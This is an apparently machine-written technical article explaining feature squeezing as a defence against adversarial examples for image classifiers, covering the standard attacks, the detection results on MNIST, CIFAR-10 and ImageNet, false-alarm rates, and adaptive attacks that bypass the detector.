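# Feature squeezing and input reconstruction as defences against adversarial examples

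## What input preprocessing tries to do and how attacks on it are modelled

An attacker can adjust the pixels of an image so that a neural network misclassifies it, even though it looks ordinary to a person. Input preprocessing defences leave the trained network unchanged and alter the image before it reaches the network. They may round the pixel values, smooth or compress the image, or rebuild it with a second network. The aim is to remove the attacker's adjustments or make them detectable.

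### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image enters the network as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels gives 784 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a colour image gives three per pixel. The layers of the network turn this list into one score per class, called a logit. The logits for an image x are written Z(x). A final function, softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "truck" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, here "cat".

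Most experiments on preprocessing use one of three datasets: MNIST (70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). Results on MNIST often do not hold on the other two.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the famous example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and a network labelled the result "gibbon" with high confidence. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces this example.

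They explain why such small changes are enough mostly with arithmetic. If part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01 the sum rises by more than 10, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less, because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. A filter therefore has to deal with a faint but highly organised pattern whose size is a poor guide to the harm it does.

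A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier, so success rates for the two are not comparable.

### Measuring a perturbation

Write δ for the perturbation, the changed image minus the original. Its size depends on the norm. The general formula, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give it, is

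‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this adds up the sizes of all the changes (L1), and with p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean distance (L2). As p grows without limit only the largest single change counts (L∞). L0 is a name for the number of pixels that differ at all. Take a greyscale picture of four pixels and two ways of altering it:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
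| One pixel moves by 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All four pixels move by 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A large change to one pixel and a small, even shift of the whole picture can have the same L1 norm, but the shift has a larger L0 norm and smaller L2 and L∞ norms. Filters also differ in how they treat these changes. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, will probably erase the single-pixel change and leave the even shift untouched.

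The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Papers give L∞ budgets on either the 0–255 scale of image files or a 0–1 scale, so a budget of 8 on the first is about 0.031 on the second.

No norm matches human perception well, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede this but keep the norms because a model that fails against small, well-defined perturbations will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too. They add that an attack does not refute a defence's claim if it exceeds the defence's stated budget or uses another norm, though it may show that the defence has little practical value.

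### Three attacks

The standard attacks all use the gradient of a loss function L(x, y), which is large when the network gives the true class y a low probability. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, while the attacker holds the weights fixed and uses gradients to find whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with the panda, asks this once and moves every pixel by the full budget:

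x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method needs a single backward pass through the network. With a large ε of 0.25, it made one of the MNIST networks in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" misclassify 89.4% of the images.

A single large step can overshoot, since the gradient changes along the way. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

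x′₀ = x,  x′ₖ₊₁ = clip(x′ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x′ₖ, y)))

The clip operation keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and inside the legal range. On the 0–255 scale, Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step and took 20 steps when ε was 16.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same loop. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a version that starts at a random point inside the budget. The attacker can repeat it from many such points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence came from networks with usable gradients, which a filter may remove.

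The third attack, from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, turns the problem round. Instead of spending a fixed budget it looks for the smallest perturbation that works. To push an image towards a target class t under the L2 norm, it uses gradient descent to minimise

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′),  where ℓ(x′) = max( [largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t] − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second, ℓ, subtracts the target's logit from the highest logit among the other classes. Suppose the target's logit is 12 and the next highest is 9, a difference of −3. If the confidence parameter κ is 0, ℓ has already reached its floor of 0, and the search can focus on shrinking the perturbation. If κ is 10, ℓ keeps falling until the target leads by 10. A high κ therefore requires a larger perturbation and produces a more confident misclassification. This matters for preprocessing because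 an example with a wide margin can lose some of it to a filter and still fool the model, whereas one made with κ = 0 is only just past the decision boundary.

The constant c balances the two terms. The attack finds it by trial, because the label never changes if c is too small and the perturbation is larger than necessary if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner also write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, so that every value of w gives a legal pixel. The attack also has L0 and L∞ versions.

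Attacks that search more carefully for small perturbations take longer to run. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reports that attacking an ImageNet model took 0.02 seconds per image with FGSM, 0.2 seconds with BIM, 21 to 29 seconds with the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, and 10 to 16 minutes with the L0 version. But FGSM's perturbations had an average L2 size of 3.0, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 for Carlini-Wagner's L2 attack, so a defence tested only against FGSM has been tested only against the fastest and least precise of these attacks.

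### Detecting an attack and neutralising it

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) write a preprocessing defence as h(g(x)), where g is the filter and h the unchanged classifier. The filter neutralises an attack if the classifier gives the filtered adversarial image the same label as the clean original. Such a defence is purification in the broad sense. Kurakin and colleagues had already proposed a measure of how often a transformation neutralises attacks, called the destruction rate. It is calculated over images that the model classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it, and is the share of these that the model classifies correctly again after the transformation.

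A detector only has to reject adversarial inputs, not recover their correct labels. Some detectors measure how far an image lies from ordinary ones. Others, including feature squeezing, compare the model's predictions before and after filtering. Rejection is useful only if the system has something sensible to do next. Xu and colleagues suggest that a drone could return to base and that an online service could exclude the client who sent the image. They also point out that a service may detect an attacker's failed attempts before the attacker finds an example that works, which silent filtering does not do.

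Many systems try both to reject adversarial examples and to label them correctly. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, therefore count a decision on an adversarial example as correct if the defence either rejects it or labels it correctly. For a clean image, they count only the correct label.

Without that second condition the problem would be trivial, since a filter that paints every image grey removes every perturbation. A neutralising filter has to preserve clean accuracy, but it may discard fine detail that the classifier needs. A detector has to keep its false positive rate low. Xu and colleagues worked with a rate of around 5%, at which a service would reject 50,000 of every million legitimate images. Robustness figures mean little without the filter's clean accuracy or the detector's false positive rate.

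### What the attacker knows

A static attacker attacks the model and ignores the defence. A grey-box attacker knows the defence's design but not its trained parameters, while a white-box attacker knows every parameter of both the model and the defence. Grey-box and white-box attackers can be adaptive, meaning they design the attack for the model and its defence together. Without the defence's real parameters, a grey-box attacker typically trains a substitute defence, attacks the substitute, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

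Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against all three kinds of attacker. The order of testing saves work because no further tests are needed if static examples get through, and if a thorough white-box attack fails, the grey-box one should fail too.

The terms "black-box" and "grey-box" change meaning from paper to paper. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses "black-box" for an attacker unaware of the defence, while other papers use it for one who knows the defence well. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of detectors by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), uses "gray box" for partial knowledge of the classifier. The definitions above apply throughout, whatever term the original paper used.

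| Source | Its term | What the attacker knows | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | grey-box | The model's parameters; unaware of the defence | Static |
| Meng and Chen | black-box | The model's parameters; nothing of the defence | Static |
| *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense* | oblivious, black-box | Unaware of the defence | Static |
| Carlini and Wagner, on detectors | black-box | The defence's design and training, not its parameters | Grey-box |
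| Aldahdooh and colleagues | grey-box | The model's training data, not its architecture | No equivalent; concerns the model only |

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that a defender should follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that everything about the design is public. A defence may keep a small secret, as a cipher keeps its key, provided the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, since the attacker may know their distribution but not their values. The researchers regard resistance to a static attacker as a bare minimum that does not predict how a defence will fare against later attacks. They allow that a spam filter whose attackers have no direct access to the model should be tested differently from a self-driving car.

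The reliability of an adaptive evaluation depends on how hard the evaluator tries to break the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted their own adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, so a defender cannot show that a defence works just by reporting that a standard attack program failed against it.

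### The appeal of preprocessing and the basic objection to it

Preprocessing is attractive mainly because it is convenient. Rounding or smoothing an image takes almost no computation and doesn't require retraining the classifier. The same filter can be used with many models. MagNet, for example, is trained only on ordinary images and uses only the classifier's final output. A defender can also combine a filter with other protection.

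The main alternative, adversarial training, changes the model itself. It attacks the model during training and adjusts the weights until the model classifies the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as minimising the average worst-case loss within the perturbation budget. Adversarial training is still effective in tests, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it scales poorly with model size, does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation and lowers accuracy on clean images.

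The objection to preprocessing is that a filter and a model together form a new model. If the filter g maps images to images and the model h maps images to labels, then h(g(x)) also maps images to labels, and a white-box attacker can run PGD or Carlini-Wagner on the combined function. Meng and Chen acknowledge that this applies to their own defence, MagNet. When they aimed Carlini and Wagner's attack at MagNet's reconstruction network, every adversarial example the attack produced evaded the defence.

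Detectors can be attacked in the same way. For a classifier with N classes, Carlini and Wagner built a combined function with N + 1 classes, where the extra class means "adversarial". They defined that class's score as (Z_D(x) + 1) times the classifier's largest logit, where Z_D(x) is the detector's score and is positive when the detector judges the image adversarial. The extra class therefore has the highest score exactly when the detector would reject the image. An attack that makes the combined function choose an ordinary wrong class fools the classifier and evades the detector at the same time. One MNIST detector that caught 98% of static examples caught none of the examples made this way, and the average L2 perturbation rose only from about 2.05 to 2.31.

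It follows that adversarial examples exist for any imperfect combination, but they need not be small or easy to find. A filter could still help by forcing the attacker to make larger, more visible changes. Guo and colleagues favoured filters that are random and have no usable derivative, hoping that even an attacker who knows both g and h would have trouble computing a gradient. Such filters risk gradient masking, which is apparent robustness that exists only because the attacker's gradients are missing, noisy or useless. Attackers have since got round it by replacing the filter's derivative with that of a smooth approximation (BPDA) or by averaging gradients over many random draws (EOT).

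## Feature squeezing: rounding colours and smoothing pixels

Feature squeezing is one of the earliest and simplest preprocessing defences. Xu and colleagues, who presented it at the NDSS security conference in February 2018, started from the observation that image files hold far more detail than a classifier needs. A pixel in an ordinary colour image can take any of about 16.8 million colours, yet people easily recognise most black-and-white pictures. An attacker can exploit the surplus detail. A squeezer is a fixed operation that removes some of it by mapping many similar inputs to one. If it maps a photograph and its adversarial copy to the same squeezed image, the classifier must give both the same label.

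Xu and colleagues tried one squeezer that rounds colours and two that smooth. None of them needs training.

### Rounding

Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of 2^i evenly spaced levels. For a value x between 0 and 1, and i bits, the formula is

squeezed x = round(x · (2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1)

At 1 bit, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and every value above it becomes 1. At 4 bits there are sixteen levels, 1/15 (about 0.067) apart. In a colour image the squeezer rounds the red, green and blue values separately. The result is still on the 0–1 scale, so the classifier doesn't need to be modified.

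Suppose an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (8 on the 0–255 scale) faces the 4-bit version. A pixel at 0.40 is on the level 6/15. If the attacker raises it to 0.431, or 6.47 fifteenths, it rounds back to 6/15 and the change disappears. A pixel at 0.42 also rounds to 6/15 when clean, but the same increase takes it to 0.451, or 6.77 fifteenths, which rounds to 7/15. The squeezed pixel has now moved by 0.067, more than twice the attacker's change.

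These two outcomes balance. On the 0–255 scale the sixteen levels are 17 apart, so if a pixel is equally likely to have any value, a push of 8 changes its rounded value by 17 in 8 cases out of 17 and has no effect in the other 9. The average change is still 8. So where pixel values are spread evenly, rounding concentrates an attacker's push in fewer pixels without shrinking it on average.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, saw both effects inside a network. They rounded the output of its first layer to 3 bits and measured the distance between the values for clean and adversarial images. Rounding reduced this distance when the attacker's budget was small, but increased it once the budget exceeded about 3 on the 0–255 scale. Perturbations also tend to grow as they pass through a network, so rounding in the later layers is more likely to do harm. In the same paper, rounding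 the values in all the layers of a CIFAR-10 network to 4 bits lowered its accuracy under FGSM from 39.3% to 19.0%, but hardly changed its clean accuracy.

One reason rounding the input helps applies mainly to MNIST, where most pixels are close to pure black or white. With a cutoff of 0.5, a change of 0.3 cannot alter the rounded value of any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8, so rounding removes nearly all of the attacker's changes.

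Colour photographs have no such gap in the middle of their range of pixel values, and rounding probably helps there by disturbing the image. If pixel values are spread evenly, rounding a CIFAR-10 image to 4 bits changes it by an L2 distance of about 1.07. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack changed CIFAR-10 images by only 0.29 to 0.36. The rounding errors have little effect on the classifier because they are largely unrelated to its weights, but they may disrupt a precisely calculated perturbation.

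### Smoothing

A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. In the 2×2 version, the window contains the pixel, its neighbours above and to the left, and the pixel diagonally above and to the left. Four values have two in the middle, and the filter uses the larger one.

Take a window with the values 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.25, whose median by this rule is 0.22. If the attacker turns the 0.21 pixel pure white, the sorted values become 0.20, 0.22, 0.25 and 1.0, and the median becomes 0.25. The filter has reduced a change of 0.79 to 0.03. But two white pixels in the same window defeat the filter, because the third smallest value is then 1.0. In a 3×3 window, the attacker would have to change five of the nine values, but the larger window also destroys more of the original picture.

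Non-local means uses a wider area. For each small patch of the image, it searches the surroundings for patches that look similar and replaces the patch with their average. In their conference talk, Xu and colleagues wrote the operation as

p′ = Σ w(p, qᵢ) · qᵢ

where p is the patch, the qᵢ are the patches found in the search, and the weight w determines how much each contributes. Random errors in the patches tend to cancel in the average, while edges stay fairly sharp because the filter averages edges with similar edges. Three numbers describe a setting: "11-3-4" means a search area of 11×11 pixels, patches of 3×3 and a filter strength of 4. Xu and colleagues left this filter out on MNIST, where similar patches are hard to find.

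### Accuracy against static attacks

To test the squeezers on their own, Xu and colleagues took the first 100 test images that a classifier labelled correctly, attacked each one and passed the results through the squeezers. The attackers were all static and used FGSM, BIM, the L∞, L2 and L0 versions of Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and JSMA. DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary by repeatedly treating the classifier as linear. JSMA is an L0 attack that changes the few pixels with the most influence on the target class.

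Xu and colleagues ran each targeted attack twice, aiming once for the next class in the list and once for the class with the lowest predicted probability. That makes eleven attacks in all. They dropped DeepFool on MNIST because it produced unrecognisable images, and JSMA on ImageNet because their computer ran out of memory. They set the attacks to produce confident misclassifications. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that they used a Carlini-Wagner confidence parameter κ of 10.

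The table gives accuracy in per cent. "All attacks" is the average over every attack on that dataset, and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) columns are for the versions of that attack targeted at the next class.

| Dataset | Squeezer | Clean | All attacks | FGSM | BIM | CW L∞ | CW L2 | CW L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.43 | 13.00 | 54 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding | 99.33 | 62.70 | 92 | 87 | 100 | 83 | 0 |
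| MNIST | 2×2 median | 99.28 | 48.10 | 61 | 16 | 70 | 51 | 39 |
| MNIST | 3×3 median | 98.95 | 55.30 | 59 | 14 | 43 | 51 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.84 | 2.27 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit rounding | 94.55 | 20.55 | 17 | 13 | 12 | 40 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit rounding | 93.11 | 44.82 | 21 | 29 | 69 | 84 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 median | 89.29 | 77.27 | 38 | 56 | 84 | 87 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-local means (11-3-4) | 91.18 | 53.00 | 27 | 46 | 80 | 84 | 11 |
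| ImageNet | None | 69.70 | 2.78 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 4-bit rounding | 68.00 | 52.11 | 5 | 4 | 66 | 84 | 38 |
| ImageNet | 2×2 median | 65.40 | 68.11 | 22 | 28 | 75 | 81 | 85 |
| ImageNet | Non-local means (11-3-4) | 65.40 | 57.11 | 10 | 25 | 77 | 87 | 43 |

The clean and attacked columns are not directly comparable because the attacks started only from images that the classifier already got right. This is how the ImageNet classifier can score higher under attack (68.11%) than on clean images (65.40%) with the same filter.

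On MNIST, rounding to 1 bit lowers clean accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point and raises accuracy on Carlini-Wagner's L∞ examples from 0% to 100%, but it doesn't help against the L0 version. That attack changed only about 5% of the pixels, but the largest change in an image was almost the full range from black to white, and a black pixel that has become white is still white after rounding. Rounding to 5 bits on CIFAR-10 doesn't help against the L0 attack either. At 4 bits on ImageNet, accuracy on the L0 examples does rise to 38%. Rounding can't repair the altered pixels, so presumably it disturbs the rest of the picture enough to upset the attack.

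L0 perturbations resemble salt-and-pepper noise, the scattered black and white specks that median filters are good at removing. On CIFAR-10, the 2×2 filter raised accuracy against Carlini-Wagner's L0 attack from 0% to 88%. It did less well on MNIST, where the attack changed a larger share of the pixels and was more likely to put two in one window. The 3×3 filter worked better there. Non-local means reached only 11% accuracy against this attack on CIFAR-10. A patch with a bright speck has few similar patches nearby, so the average may consist largely of the damaged patch itself.

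The 2×2 median filter was the best single squeezer on both colour datasets. On CIFAR-10, it raised average accuracy under attack from 2.27% to 77.27% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%. That roughly doubles the error rate on clean images, from about 5% to 11%, which is a large drawback if attacks are rare.

A filter can also stop a targeted attack without recovering the right label. In an earlier test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, reported in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) found that the 2×2 median filter cut the success rate of targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks from 100% to less than 4%. But the classifier labelled only 67% to 70% of the filtered images correctly, and it gave most of the rest a wrong label other than the attacker's target.

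Lin and colleagues later tested 5-bit rounding followed by a 2×2 median filter on CIFAR-10, with much less encouraging results. They made adversarial examples on a separate network and transferred them to the target network. With a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy on FGSM examples was 63% without squeezing and 62% with it. On PGD examples, squeezing raised accuracy from 64% to 70%. When they made PGD examples using the target network's own gradients, squeezing raised accuracy only from 1% to 2%.

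### Rounding and adversarial training together

A defender can also put a squeezer in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Xu and colleagues tried this with the 1-bit squeezer on all 10,000 MNIST test images. They compared the squeezer alone, adversarial training alone, and both together.

Against FGSM with a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network with the squeezer reached 93.03% accuracy, compared with 92.38% for a network trained on FGSM examples of the same size. Training on PGD examples was more effective, and beat the squeezer at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.4, however, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 14.84%, while the ordinary network with the squeezer reached 87.60% and PGD training combined with the squeezer reached 94.21%.

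The collapse at 0.4 is not very surprising, since the training used a budget of 0.3. The squeezer still rounds a pure black pixel raised to 0.4 back to black, and only a push of 0.5 or more can turn it white. The two defences therefore fail at different points, which is a good reason to combine them. But the result depends on MNIST images being mostly black and white and on the attacker ignoring the squeezer, so it is weak evidence that the combination would do as well on photographs.

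### Comparing two predictions

Xu and colleagues advise against using a squeezer alone. An attacker who knows about the 1-bit squeezer could build an image using only the pixel values 0.49 and 0.51. The image would look plain grey to a person, but rounding would turn it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

Their detector therefore runs the classifier on both the original image and the squeezed version. Squeezing should make little difference to the prediction for an ordinary image, so if the prediction changes a great deal, the image is probably adversarial. This comparison would flag the grey picture, because the classifier is unlikely to make the same prediction before and after rounding.

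Write g(x) for the list of class probabilities that the classifier produces. The score for one squeezer is the L1 distance between the two lists:

score = ‖g(x) − g(squeezed x)‖₁

The score is 0 when the predictions before and after squeezing are identical, and 2 when the classifier gives one class a probability of 1 before squeezing and a different class a probability of 1 after. The defender doesn't know which attack to expect, and different squeezers suit different attacks, so the joint detector calculates a score for each squeezer and uses the largest. It rejects the image if that score is above a threshold.

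Setting the threshold requires no adversarial examples. Xu and colleagues scored a set of legitimate images and chose a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. They did use adversarial examples to choose the squeezers, trying several combinations and keeping the one with the best detection results. The detector also adds computation, since with three squeezers the classifier must process every image four times.

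The threshold is only 0.0029 on MNIST, because squeezing hardly affects the predictions for clean digits. On CIFAR-10 it is 1.1402, more than half the maximum score, mostly because of the median filter. Used alone, the filter needs a threshold of 1.1296 on CIFAR-10 to stay within the 5% limit, while 5-bit rounding needs only 0.3301. Because the method takes the largest score, the squeezer that damages clean images most effectively sets the threshold for all of them. The other two squeezers therefore add little, raising the share of successful adversarial examples caught on CIFAR-10 from 83.6% with the median filter alone to 84.5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a separate threshold for each squeezer might work better.

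With a threshold that high, an input can pass even when squeezing changes its predicted class. Suppose the model gives an adversarial picture of a cat probabilities of 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat, then 0.3 for dog and 0.7 for cat after squeezing. Squeezing has recovered the correct label, but the score is |0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7| = 1.0, below the threshold of 1.1402, so the detector accepts the picture as legitimate.

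When only two classes have significant probability, the score is twice the probability that moves from one to the other. If the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.57 or less and the correct class the rest, the example will go undetected even if squeezing makes the classifier certain of the correct answer. This may be why the detector caught only 77% of DeepFool examples on CIFAR-10, although the median filter alone restored the correct label to 83% of them. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and its examples had an average confidence of only 73%.

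### Detection rates

Xu and colleagues set the thresholds on half of their images and tested the detectors on the other half. The detection rates below cover only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding, 2×2 median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit rounding, 2×2 median, non-local means (13-3-2) | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
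| ImageNet | 5-bit rounding, 2×2 median, non-local means (11-3-4) | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The ImageNet detector's false-positive rate was well above its 5% target. Xu and colleagues had only 900 legitimate ImageNet images to split between setting the threshold and testing it, so a threshold that fitted one half did not quite fit the other.

The detection rates are averages over a particular mix of attacks, and the rates for individual attacks differ widely. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught all the examples from Carlini-Wagner's L2 attack and at least 98% of those from its L∞ and L0 versions, but 55% of BIM examples and only 21% of FGSM examples. On ImageNet it caught 64% of BIM examples and 43% of FGSM examples. These two attacks, the simplest, take a fraction of a second per image and were the hardest to detect. Since FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 85% of images, about two thirds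 of all FGSM attempts would have fooled the classifier and passed the detector. A static attacker could achieve this by luck, just by choosing the fastest attack.

Xu and colleagues found this surprising. They suspected that FGSM and BIM make larger perturbations than the newer attacks, and that their squeezers work better on small ones. This is plausible for FGSM but doesn't fit their measurements for BIM, whose perturbations on CIFAR-10 were smaller than those of Carlini-Wagner's L∞ attack in both L2 and L∞ norm. The point at which each attack stops may matter more. Carlini-Wagner stops once it reaches the required margin, whereas BIM keeps increasing the loss until its steps run out. If squeezing leaves a BIM example on the wrong side of the boundary, the predictions before and after squeezing agree and the score is low.

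Later tests of the detector by Aldahdooh and colleagues support this reading. They used static attacks, again with a false positive rate of about 5%. The average detection rate was 94.6% on MNIST but 43.9% on CIFAR-10, 35.1% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 28.6% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

Detection fell as the attacks grew stronger. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 73.6% of PGD examples with an L2 budget of 0.25 and 45.4% with a budget of 0.5. For PGD with an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, it caught 8.2%. With a budget of 16, it caught only 0.2% of adversarial images but rejected 5.1% of clean ones. At that budget, the attack made the classifier so consistently wrong that squeezing no longer changed its prediction.

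Researchers still compare new detectors with feature squeezing. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) calls it one of the best-established detectors that work by filtering, but notes that it applies only to image classifiers and that attackers can design examples to avoid it. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) ran it on CIFAR-10 as a baseline for their own detector. They measured how often it correctly sorted images into clean and adversarial, so guessing would score about 50%. Feature squeezing scored 86.0% on Carlini-Wagner, 74.4% on PGD, 60.9% on FGSM and 50.0% on an attack that alters an image's frequency content. These figures also count the clean images it rightly accepted, so they are not comparable with the detection rates above, but it again did worse on FGSM than on Carlini-Wagner.

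### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half the images in these tests were adversarial. A real service would receive mostly ordinary images, so a larger share of its alarms would be false. Axelsson (1999) described this problem for systems that detect intruders on computer networks, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He illustrated it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick people the test detects.

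The same calculation works for feature squeezing. If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

If one input in 1,000 is a successful adversarial example, a million inputs include 1,000 attacks. The CIFAR-10 detector catches about 845 of them, but it also rejects 4.93% of the other 999,000 inputs, or about 49,250 legitimate images. Only 1.7% of the inputs it rejects are attacks. The figure is 1.0% for the ImageNet detector and only 2.4% for the MNIST detector, even though the latter detects 98% of attacks.

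Catching more attacks would barely help. Even if the CIFAR-10 detector caught every attack, only 2.0% of its alarms would be real. The false positive rate limits that share, as Axelsson found for intrusion detection. For half the alarms to be real at its current detection rate, the detector could reject at most about one legitimate image in 1,200.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, for a comparison with MagNet, the detection rate fell to 62%. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, 4.6% of alarms would be real. On MNIST, lowering the false positive rate to 0.40% reduced detection to 79%, and 16% of alarms would be real at the same attack rate. A lower threshold has the opposite effect. In their earlier note, Xu and colleagues had chosen the threshold that gave the highest overall accuracy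 on a balanced set of images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of adversarial examples but rejected 20% of clean images. They attributed the false alarms to the classifier, which was right on only 78% of clean images and often changed its prediction when the filter altered them slightly.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what follows an alarm. Asking a user to take another photograph is a minor inconvenience, but sending a drone back to base one time in twenty would make it useless. An online service could also count alarms per client instead of acting on each one, since the detector flags some attempts that fail to fool the classifier. Xu and colleagues report that it flagged 20% to 25% of these, several times the rate for legitimate images. But only about 25 attempts had failed on each of the colour datasets, and roughly half of those went into the test, so the true rate could be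 quite different.

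## Attacks designed against feature squeezing

The attackers in those tests ignored the squeezers. An attacker who takes them into account must make the classifier mislabel the image while keeping the difference between its predictions before and after squeezing below the detector's threshold. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this for every image they attacked. They were testing whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. Feature squeezing suited this test because it combines squeezers that work against different kinds of perturbation. Xu and colleagues shared their code with them and received the attack code in return.

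### One squeezer at a time

He et al. first attacked each squeezer separately. They took 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those the classifier got wrong, and ran an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on the rest.

The median filter was easy to attack. Its output is always the value of one pixel in the window, so a small change to that pixel changes the output by the same amount, and an attacker can use gradient descent through the filter as if it were another layer of the network. He et al. added the filter to the model and attacked the two together.

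Rounding is harder to attack because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Moving a pixel from 0.20 to 0.21 usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to change the pixel. He et al. instead ran the optimiser against the classifier without rounding. After each step, they rounded the current image and checked whether the classifier mislabelled the result. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. The attack worked, though they acknowledge that this method isn't guaranteed to succeed.

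The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations. Almost every attack succeeded on 100% of the images, including all those shown here.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter (3×3 on MNIST, 2×2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Joint detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filters in the table gave no protection. A 5×5 filter on MNIST even made the attack easier, with an average perturbation of 0.612, presumably because it also wipes out much of the digit. Attacks on 1-bit rounding did require larger perturbations. A black pixel has to rise by at least 0.5 before its rounded value changes, and an L2 perturbation of 3.86 is enough to do that to about 60 of the 784 pixels. The benefit disappears quickly at higher bit depths. With 2 bits the average perturbation was 1.69, and with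 3 it was 1.43, hardly more than with no defence.

### The joint detector

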